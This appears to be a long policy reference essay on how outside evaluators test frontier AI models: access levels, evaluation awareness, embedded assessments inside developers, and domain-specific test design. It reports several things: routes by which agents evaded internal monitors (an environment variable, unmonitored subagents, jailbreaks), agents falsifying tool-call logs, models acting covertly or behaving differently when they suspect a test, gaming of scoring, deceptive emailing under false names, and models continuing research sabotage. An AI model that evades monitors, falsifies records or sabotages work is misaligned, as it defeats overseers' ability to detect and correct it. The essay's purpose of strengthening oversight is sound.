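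METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but this arrangement is a weaker form of independence than SecureBio describes, because readers can't easily tell whether a company that approves a report has removed only its trade secrets.

Incomplete access also makes models harder to compare. AISI, for example, had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning text. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators working inside a company agree on their access rights before they begin, and outside evaluators would benefit from doing the same.

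### Does evaluation awareness make white-box access necessary?

In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators can no longer do their job properly without access to a model's internals. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Its reasoning text sometimes shows that it has recognised the test, but not always. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to see the model's internal signals and, where possible, change them.

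The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour comes from Apollo's work with OpenAI on o3, a model from 2025. When the researchers removed reasoning in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

There is also evidence that reasoning text misses some awareness. Anthropic found signs of unwritten awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. In another analysis, using a tool that translates internal signals into text, signs of awareness appeared 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it.

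These rates don't necessarily mean that the results are far off. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of runs and always behaves well in those. If the evaluator sees bad behaviour in a share b of all runs, the rate in the other runs is

b / (1 − a).

If she observes bad behaviour in 2% of runs, the corrected rate is 2.1% when a is 6.5%, 2.4% when a is 16%, and 20% when a is 90%. The correction also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise a test whether or not it is tempted to misbehave. If it mainly recognises tests that give it an opportunity to do something terrible, she could miss most of the danger even when a is low.

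Apollo wants evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and always affects the results. This is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence doesn't establish that the assumption is true.

Black-box access becomes inadequate when a model stops mentioning tests. Transformer reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without saying so. Evaluators might be able to tell which from the model's activations, but not from more of its reasoning text.

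A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test, as when Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulated and attacked them. Evaluators therefore need to know both whether the model has recognised a test and what it believes about the test.

White-box tools can't yet reliably show whether a model believes it is being tested. A probe, a simple detector trained to find a pattern in activations, might respond to an artificial style of writing rather than to that belief. Anthropic considered its own internal evidence about Mythos 5's unwritten doubts inconclusive. Results from steering, which changes the internal signals while the model runs, are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic suppressed signals related to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. This may be because the models stopped suspecting a test, but the intervention could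 also have disturbed something else.

Some of the access Apollo asks for is not white-box. Raw reasoning text and versions with fewer safeguards belong to AL1, and fine-tuning belongs to AL2. The o3 experiment required the researchers to edit the model's reasoning, which a developer could allow through an interface without exposing any activations.

Evaluators have the strongest case for access to a model's internals when its developer justifies releasing it by claiming that it doesn't deceive people. The case is weaker when they are testing whether the model can explain a laboratory technique, because a helpful-only version and more time would usually help more. A model could deliberately fail such a test, but evaluators can also check for that by fine-tuning it.

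### Access without handing over the weights

Charnock and colleagues point out that white-box access doesn't require the evaluator to have a copy of the weights. The model can stay on the developer's servers while she uses a controlled interface:

1. She sends in examples of text that does and doesn't show test awareness.
2. The server runs the model on them and trains a probe on its activations.
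3. She runs her test through the same server, which returns the model's text and a score from the probe for each token.
4. The raw activations and the weights never leave.

Giving evaluators probe scores instead of raw activations greatly reduces what a thief could take. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 8,000 numbers per token, and each number takes two bytes. Raw activations for a million tokens would fill 1.6 terabytes, while the scores from one probe would take two megabytes.

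The EU Code recommends limiting how fast an interface can send out data. At one gigabyte per day, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 1,000 days. But such a limit doesn't stop every kind of reverse engineering. In the earlier example, 8,000 lists of 100,000 scores would total 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per score, so someone could work out the model's width in two days. Developers also need to restrict which data leave. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends several layers of protection against insiders and cyberattacks.

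An interface limits the evaluator to the methods it supports, which makes it hard to explore unexpected results. She also has to trust that the developer is running the right model and reporting the scores honestly. For exploratory work, she might do better to visit the company and examine activations on its machines.

A secure enclave could reduce the need for trust. It is a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. The developer could put in the model's weights and the evaluator could put in her test questions, without either seeing what the other put in. Secrecy matters to evaluators too, and SecureBio, for example, keeps some tasks private to check whether models have seen the others. But Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large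 computations, and that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time.

For now, controlled interfaces and supervised visits are more practical, and they weaken the argument that white-box testing is too dangerous because of the risk of theft. Apollo proposes giving outsiders access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. This is a good default for a few well-vetted evaluators, because the company has already built the tools. However, a company could avoid sharing a model's internals by not examining them itself.

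An evaluator who steers an agent may be trying to make it believe that its actions are real, and the agent may behave worse as a result. She should therefore give it only simulated targets, even if she would let the unsteered version go online.

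## Working inside the developer

Even an evaluator with the deepest access described so far can know little about how a developer uses its own model. Companies now have their strongest agents write code, run experiments and help train later models, sometimes with fewer guardrails than the public versions. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can examine those agents in use, along with the people and software meant to control them.

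### What an insider can examine

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by a team led by the research organisation GovAI. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents.

The system covered only activity it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read as they run) made an agent's activity appear to come from elsewhere, so the agent could avoid the monitors. A bug also left subagents, the helpers that do parts of an agent's work, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. Basic jailbreaks also worked against the monitors, even when the monitors had a warning about the attack.

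Testing the model through an API would not have revealed the first two flaws, because they were in the company's own software. METR thought the environment variable would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's systems.

Monitoring prevents harm only if it covers the harmful action, recognises it and alerts someone in time. If c, d and r are the probabilities of these three things, each given the ones before it, the chance of stopping a harmful action is

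c × d × r.

In METR's tests, monitors that could read an agent's reasoning caught 80% of bad behaviour on average, compared with 52% for monitors that couldn't. If a company monitored 99.9% of its agents' actions and staff responded in time to 90% of correct alarms, it would stop about 72% of harmful actions with monitors that could read the reasoning and 47% with monitors that couldn't.

This assumes that the company monitors harmful actions as often as harmless ones, which may be badly wrong. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the cyber evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator inside the company can check what the 0.1% figure leaves out, whereas an outsider might find it reassuring.

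An embedded evaluator can also examine what a developer's internal agents are allowed to do. Anthropic reports that it sandboxes only some of its internal agents. An evaluator there could ask how the company chose which ones to sandbox, look for agents with passwords they don't need, and try to break out of the sandboxes the company actually uses. The GovAI team didn't know of anyone who had tried this kind of assessment.

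Staff can explain things that nobody wrote down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, drew on a detailed questionnaire about capabilities, internal AI use and monitoring, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered. It also included the findings from the Anthropic pilot. METR found that the companies varied in how thoroughly they tracked internal computing use, and an agent with untracked computing power might keep running without anyone noticing. But a questionnaire depends on honest and well-informed answers. An embedded evaluator can check what managers say against the logs and ask the engineers who handled an alarm why they closed it.

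### Training runs and final checkpoints

An insider can also test a model while the company is still training it. During one stage of OpenAI's training of o3, for example, the share of cases in which the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who tests only the finished model can't tell when such a change began or which training tasks came just before it.

Apollo Research warns that a model may begin to scheme during training and later stop showing it in its written reasoning, either because it has learned to phrase that reasoning innocently or because it no longer writes those thoughts down. An evaluator who sees only the final checkpoint could then wrongly conclude that the model does not scheme.

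Apollo therefore wants outsiders to assess training runs. They would test several checkpoints, find where a worrying tendency increased, and examine the data and tasks the company used between those checkpoints. They might not need all the training material. If 1% of the tasks reward bad behaviour, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though the evaluator still has to recognise it.

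According to Apollo Research, developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could, but studying scheming takes different skills, which specialists can apply at several companies. An outsider could also review secret material and publish only the conclusion. Apollo does this work itself, so it stands to benefit from the argument.

In posts on 29 and 30 September 2026, Apollo argued that tests of final checkpoints could not have caught that summer's failures. The argument is convincing in OpenAI's case, because an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face and a test just before public release would have come too late. OpenAI also admitted in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company suspended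 access to the model.

The argument is weaker for Anthropic. Its later hacking exercise, which had no permitted solution, exposed Mythos 5's harmful behaviour, and an evaluator needs only the finished model to run that exercise. But better tests of finished models may not be enough either. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in the version of Opus that researchers had encouraged to game its scoring, although that version was strongly inclined to join the simulated attack on Hugging Face.

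### Testing on the company's own systems

In most of the agentic tests described so far, the evaluator builds a sandbox and connects it to the model through an API. An embedded evaluator can run the agent in the company's own environment, with the same monitors and permissions as its employees' agents. This removes much of the doubt about whether a sandbox resembles the real system.

Having the evaluator work inside the developer also reduces some security risks. The developer doesn't have to send powerful credentials over the internet or trust the evaluator's network, and it can require her to use company laptops in a supervised room. If something goes wrong, she may already know the systems and have permission to investigate.

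But the agent may be much closer to things it could damage, because internal agents can have access to model weights, production code or the controls for starting a training run. The five steps of reach used earlier don't capture this danger, because they measure access to the outside world. A sandbox with no internet connection could still have a route to the company's most valuable files. The evaluator should therefore list forbidden internal systems as carefully as external ones, and use harmless stand-ins for the weights when testing whether an agent can steal them.

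Attacking live monitors can also set off false alarms or interrupt other people's work. The company can label the evaluator's traffic so that staff recognise it, but the label must be hidden from the monitors, or the test won't show how they handle ordinary traffic.

An evaluator working inside a developer may overhear a conversation about an unannounced product and later take a job with a competitor. The GovAI team suggests restricted work areas and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. Companies also worry that courts could order the release of sensitive reports, as a US court did with a security consultant's report on a data breach at Capital One. OpenAI has had more reason to worry since California sued it in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control".

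### Seven questions to settle first

In September 2026, the GovAI team set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before starting:

| Question | Main options | What the team recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What will evaluators examine? | Any part of the company that affects safety | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models |
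| How will they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long will they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When will they assess the company? | When it chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If continuous work isn't possible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
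| What terms will apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand, and require reasons for any refusal of information |
| What will they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No set person, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

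The three priority areas cover different failures. If monitoring fails to notice a harmful agent, limits on its access may still contain it, and a well-aligned model is less likely to attempt harm. The team also wants evaluators to eventually report to a government body if a company leaves a serious problem unresolved.

The argument for continuous assessment is that companies keep changing their models, tools and monitors, so a good result in March may no longer apply by June. Other industries already use continuous assessment. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

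The main difficulty is finding enough qualified people. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six. They had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. When there aren't enough evaluators for continuous work, the team accepts flexible reviews as a temporary substitute, but doesn't consider them equivalent.

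### From the September promises to the November agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an embedded team of outside evaluators with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk-assessment staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no comparable commitment. Anthropic has since announced a partnership of this kind, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's cyber incidents.

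OpenAI already had a policy of using outside evaluators. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the evaluators' work as confirming the company's safety claims or adding to the evidence for them. OpenAI also hoped the evaluators would protect against blind spots and make its work more transparent.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each embedded a researcher at OpenAI to test its internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two had access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and use their users' full permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its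 production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors and sets out rules on scope, security, disputes, staff discussions, conflicts of interest and publication. These are the main terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Important terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
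| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; both sides intend a further study of about eight weeks in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

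(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for doing well.)

Apollo's assessment, the most ambitious, will test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests can't get them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These claims cover much that an ordinary tester can't see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) as examples of behaviour OpenAI's alignment tests should capture.

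The agreements still fall short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of partners but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes an OpenAI footnote conceding that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed. Mikita Balesni, who recently left OpenAI, recalls that auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there, although Altman had already promised much more.

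In many cases, OpenAI can approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It can also withhold information from Apollo on the grounds that sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Those can be good reasons, but an assessor may be unable to challenge a refusal if OpenAI alone decides when they apply.

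Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticises the lack of access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. She argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that colleagues help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, that no standards for embedded work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The pilots may well lead to better agreements, but the access they provide now is not "employee-like".

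### Access is not evidence

Evaluators who work inside the developer can still reach wrong conclusions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that access produces useful results.

In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR and Redwood couldn't query the model involved. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found that agents had falsified the record of their tool calls in about 7% of the reviewed transcripts. They relied heavily on other AI agents to read the material, and admitted that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, complained that the results often lacked important details or were wrong.

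The GovAI team replies that evaluators should compare several sources, for example by testing a monitor, reading its logs and interviewing the people who respond to its alarms. It also wants detailed reports that explain the evidence and its limits. This would help readers judge a conclusion, but it won't correct a log that an agent has falsified. To prevent falsification, the company needs records that its agents can't change.

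### Dependence and payment

An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them. She may also depend on the company for her next contract or hope for a job there. The GovAI team suggests rotating evaluators, requiring a waiting period before they join a company they have assessed, and having colleagues who aren't embedded review their findings. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems.

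Payment creates a similar problem even if nobody intends to buy a favourable result. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosing financial relationships, using standard terms so companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and developing payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded work rule out significant commercial ties and payment that depends on the findings.

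Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and refuses work that would require it to misrepresent its results. These rules address personal conflicts of interest, but not an organisation's wish to be invited back. Goodfire's arrangement looks the least independent of the four, since its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Thezvi compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as an outside check on OpenAI.

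### Who can withhold the findings

Publication rights have varied widely, even between assessments by the same evaluator. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies shared private information and let METR publish without their approval. The published version doesn't mark every place where METR removed supporting context, however. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. For the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted from it, and said they expected more openness in future.

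Apollo negotiated better terms with OpenAI in November. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms resemble the ones Amodei proposed for Anthropic, which would allow redactions for security, legal privilege, commercial secrets and other people's confidential information.

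What employees tell Apollo is harder to publish, because Apollo must either establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can reveal the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an engineer mentions that her team has been ignoring an alarm, but no document shows this and OpenAI won't confirm it, readers may learn that something is missing but not what it is. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but also from true statements that have no written record.

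Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. This is a serious gap, because embedding evaluators is supposed to reveal how companies manage those models.

Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of a flaw in a monitor could help people or agents exploit it. The GovAI team proposes giving companies a narrow right to redact and evaluators the final say over the rest. The team also discusses an exit clause that would let a company block the findings entirely. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would make the published assessments look better than the full set. If ten companies agreed to assessments and the three with the worst results used the clause, the public would see only the seven better reports. In its final recommendations, the team therefore calls for guarantees that a company can't block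 publication.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. These are separate from the access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what access an evaluator gets. An evaluator with white-box access could still provide little assurance if she had only one week or relied on the company's unverified claims for everything else.

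| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for leading AI systems |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
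| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider examination of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

OpenAI's November agreements seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The assessors get much more private information than an API tester would, but each studies a narrow subject and OpenAI controls much of what they see. An assessment of the whole company would also have to cover its security and how its managers make safety decisions.

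None of these agreements comes close to AAL-4. To rule out deception, an evaluator would need to know that the company hadn't hidden a model, altered its logs or kept the relevant employees away from her. Even if the company is honest, she can't know this when it chooses which documents she reads and which people she interviews.

An assurance level also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. For example, a finding that OpenAI's monitors work could lapse when the company gives its agents a new tool or trains a model whose reasoning reveals less. Evaluators can repeat the test if they still work inside the company, but may not learn of the change if their six weeks there have ended.

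## Setting access by domain

The harm being tested for should determine how far the agent can reach, which version of the model the evaluator gets, and who may run the test. A chemist can use text alone to find out whether a model would coach a poisoner, but a security tester who wants to know whether it can break into a network has to let it try.

The table lists proposed defaults for four domains. These defaults and the access plan at the end of the section are this reference's own synthesis. No developer, government or standards body has adopted them.

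| Domain | Where to start | Least reach for the agent's part | Safeguards to switch off | Whom to admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Text only | Sealed sandbox with design software and a simulated laboratory robot | Refusals and biology classifiers, in ability tests only | Vetted biosecurity specialists and government institutes |
| Persuasion | Text only, with consenting volunteers | Simulated accounts, or a connection to volunteers alone | Refusals to persuade, but not filters that protect participants | Social scientists with approval from an ethics board |
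| Cyber | An agent in a sealed sandbox | The same, plus a simulated internet for testing whether it stays in scope | Refusals and misuse classifiers, but not monitors that stop unauthorised actions | Professional security testers who can supervise runs at any hour |
| Loss of control | An agent with simulated tools | The same, or a sealed copy of the company's systems | None in the main test | A few specialists who can also see the model's reasoning |

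### Biology and chemistry

A person who wants to make a weapon with a model's help still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Text-only testing can determine whether the model can answer questions about the relevant science correctly, whether it adds to what people can find on the web, and whether the released version refuses. Trials with people come closer to measuring the actual harm. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage in a sequence of laboratory tasks, and that result is a good reason to start with text-only testing.

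Agents could change this because, with design software, they can do computer work that used to require a trained biologist, and with a laboratory robot, they can also do some of the physical handling.

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *ABC-Bench*. They gave eight models a command line, Python and some biology software, and ran each model ten times on three tasks. One task was to design pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together. Another was to disguise such pieces from the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The third was to write a program that makes a laboratory robot join DNA. Biologists with a doctorate or similar experience tried the same tasks without AI, for up to five hours each. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit.

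| Task | Experts' average | Models' averages | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | Three models refused more than half the time |
| Evading order checks | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 (four models) | Three models always refused, and a fourth did so over 90% of the time |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | Rare |

The models did better than the average expert on every task for which the models have a usable score, but the comparison favours the models. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and they had to write code for work they would normally do by hand or with a dedicated design tool. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and found coding errors in several of the experts' submissions.

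The refusals leave a bigger gap in the results. The instructions for the evasion task hid its purpose, but the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic recognised it and declined. This is good behaviour, but it means the test can't be used to tell how well those models would do without their safety training. To measure that, an evaluator needs a helpful-only version.

Liu and colleagues also tried a real robot, using o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, and harmless DNA from a commercial kit. All three attempts worked, but with so few, the true success rate could be as low as 29%. A person also did much of the job, supplying the kit's instructions, photographing the robot's deck, loading each program and pasting error messages back to the model until the program ran.

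The model succeeded more often here than in the simulated version of the task, probably because it didn't always check its work in the simulation. A low score in a simulator may therefore understate what a patient person could accomplish with the model.

How much these abilities matter depends on the rest of the project. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a beginner wants to make bacteria glow, which requires a correct design and successful laboratory work. If he gets the design right 20% of the time and the laboratory work right 5% of the time, he succeeds 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.05). An agent that raises the design figure to 90% would give him a 4.5% chance. If a robot then raised the laboratory figure to 50%, his chance would be 45%. Good design agents may therefore change little while the laboratory work remains hard, but a great deal once it becomes easy. Evaluators should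 track what automated laboratories can do and who can use them, as well as testing models.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) rightly objects that earlier tests measure only knowledge, or let agents use biological tools only for side tasks, so the risk from agents that design biological changes by themselves remains unquantified. But an agent allowed to pursue a dangerous design to the end of a test might succeed, so evaluators should use harmless stand-ins and accept some remaining doubt about the risk.

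It is also hard to tell how much a biology scaffold adds to the danger. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) compares two biology agents, Biomni and K-Dense Analyst, with three ordinary chatbots on a four-level scale of harmfulness. The prompts weren't uniform, and the systems may run on different models, so a difference in their ratings could have several causes. Lee and colleagues changed only the scaffold in their chemistry tests, so their design is a better one to copy.

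The agent's part of a biology test rarely needs more than a sealed sandbox with the design software, stored documentation and a robot simulator. A real robot should handle only harmless materials, with a person beside it. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests include buying materials. A real order would involve a supplier who may not know about the test, so the evaluator should use a mock shop or a supplier who has agreed to take part.

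The evaluator should switch off refusals and biology classifiers when measuring ability, and test the released version separately. The evaluator should admit people who already handle hazardous knowledge responsibly, including staff of government institutes.

### Persuasion

Persuasive text can do harm as soon as someone reads it, for example by convincing a pensioner to transfer his savings, so text-only trials like those of Hackenburg and colleagues can measure its effect directly.

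Besides holding a conversation, an agent can choose whom to contact, look up their interests, open accounts under several names and write to thousands of people at once. At 14 minutes per conversation, a canvasser working without breaks could talk to 34 people in an eight-hour day, while an agent holding 1,000 conversations at a time could talk to 34,000.

However, most strangers wouldn't answer. If an agent writes to 100,000 people, 1% reply, and it persuades 5% of those to do something, it has persuaded 50 people. If 10% reply, it persuades 500. The reply rate matters as much as the agent's skill in conversation, but an ordinary trial can't measure it because everyone in the trial has already agreed to talk.

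To find the reply rate, evaluators should recruit volunteers rather than let the agent write to strangers, who haven't consented and may be upset or deceived, like the maintainers whom Claude Mythos 5 emailed under false names during AISI's July test. The volunteers would agree to receive some messages from unfamiliar accounts over the next two months, without knowing which messages are part of the test. Companies run similar drills to see which employees click on fake phishing emails. The agent's network connection should reach only the volunteers, and the evaluator should tell them afterwards which messages were part of the test. Volunteers who expect a test may be more suspicious than other people, so the measured reply rate would probably be too low.

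If the evaluator only wants to know whether the agent would deceive people or open false accounts, she doesn't need human readers. A second model can play the strangers, and the agent can open the accounts on a simulated social network.

Persuasion testing is unusual because it exposes participants to the model's output. The evaluator may need to switch off refusals to write political arguments or sales pitches, but should keep any filter that blocks abuse or encouragement of self-harm.

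The testers should be social scientists who know how to run trials with people and who answer to an ethics board. They don't need the clearances that a biology tester might, because conversations about subjects like tax policy don't help anyone build a weapon. They do need secure storage for personal data and for the most effective transcripts. Universities can do much of the work in this domain because query access to the model is usually enough.

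### Cyber

Text-only testing can show whether a model explains a security flaw correctly, finds one in code it reads, or writes an attack for a person to run. This is enough to judge how much the model would help a skilled attacker working with it.

A text-only test can't show whether the model could do the whole job, which is what the most serious thresholds concern. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model can reach the Critical cyber level in two ways. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Running the model's code and reporting back counts as human help, so no text-only test could establish that a model is Critical.

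But live access isn't necessary either. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. It had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

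Anyone can install a browser and an operating system on their own machine, so tests like these can run without touching anyone else's. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access during Astra's development. For attacks on whole networks, evaluators can use cyber ranges such as AISI's "The Last Ones". Live access is most dangerous in this domain because the ability being tested is what would let the agent harm outsiders, as happened in the summer of 2026. Evaluators should therefore use a sealed sandbox by default, even for the strongest claims about ability.

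Switching off the right safeguard matters a great deal. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reports how often different models complete advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the usual filters and 2.0% with the filters removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at security work, completed 95.0%. Almost all the refusals came from the model itself, so an evaluator who asked only for "classifiers off" would have measured its manners and learned little about its ability. (Completing a request here means responding to it, and the attack in the response may not work.)

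The evaluator should keep any monitor that stops the agent from exceeding its permissions. OpenAI runs such a monitor with Astra, separately from its misuse filters, and the monitor can halt a task automatically. OpenAI warns that false alarms may interrupt legitimate work and long agent runs. If the monitor ends a run, the evaluator should record the run as stopped, not failed.

A cyber test can also produce dangerous results even if the agent never leaves its sandbox. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking the new version of ExploitBench. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, Astra's successor for security work, built working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run. Until someone fixes these flaws, anyone who gets the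 test records could use them to attack real systems. The evaluator needs encrypted storage and an agreed way to report the flaws to the software's makers before she publishes anything.

The right testers depend on the target. For instance, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested OpenAI's less restricted cyber models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two unknown flaws in software that manages data for the plant's protective relays. OpenAI adjusted its safeguards after the tests. General hackers might have lacked the equipment or not known which settings mattered.

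Developers can admit many more people when testing whether outsiders can hijack an agent. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents with hidden instructions. A small team of specialists could not make that many attempts. The contestants succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. They don't need a helpful-only model or internal documents for this kind of test, because it is meant to give them the same access an ordinary criminal would have.

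### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't correct or stop it. It could begin inside an AI company, where a model working as a research assistant might weaken the safeguards on a later model, hide a bug in a monitoring system or corrupt training data, as AISI explains.

Text-only testing shows little about whether a model would sabotage the research of the organization using it. An evaluator can ask the model, but its answer is only a claim about its behaviour. To observe the behaviour, she has to give the model a research task, tools and an opportunity to sabotage the work.

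In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, UK AISI tested four Claude models in 297 scenarios. In each scenario, the model acted as a research agent at an AI company and had to finish a task by itself. The scenarios varied in the research's purpose, its method, and whether it threatened the model's own continued operation. UK AISI found no case in which a model started to sabotage the work on its own. A grading model had flagged some runs, but people read them and concluded that the grader was wrong.

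In a separate test, AISI gave each model the record of a task in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the research. A good assistant would notice and report this.

| Model | Cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (preview) | 0% |

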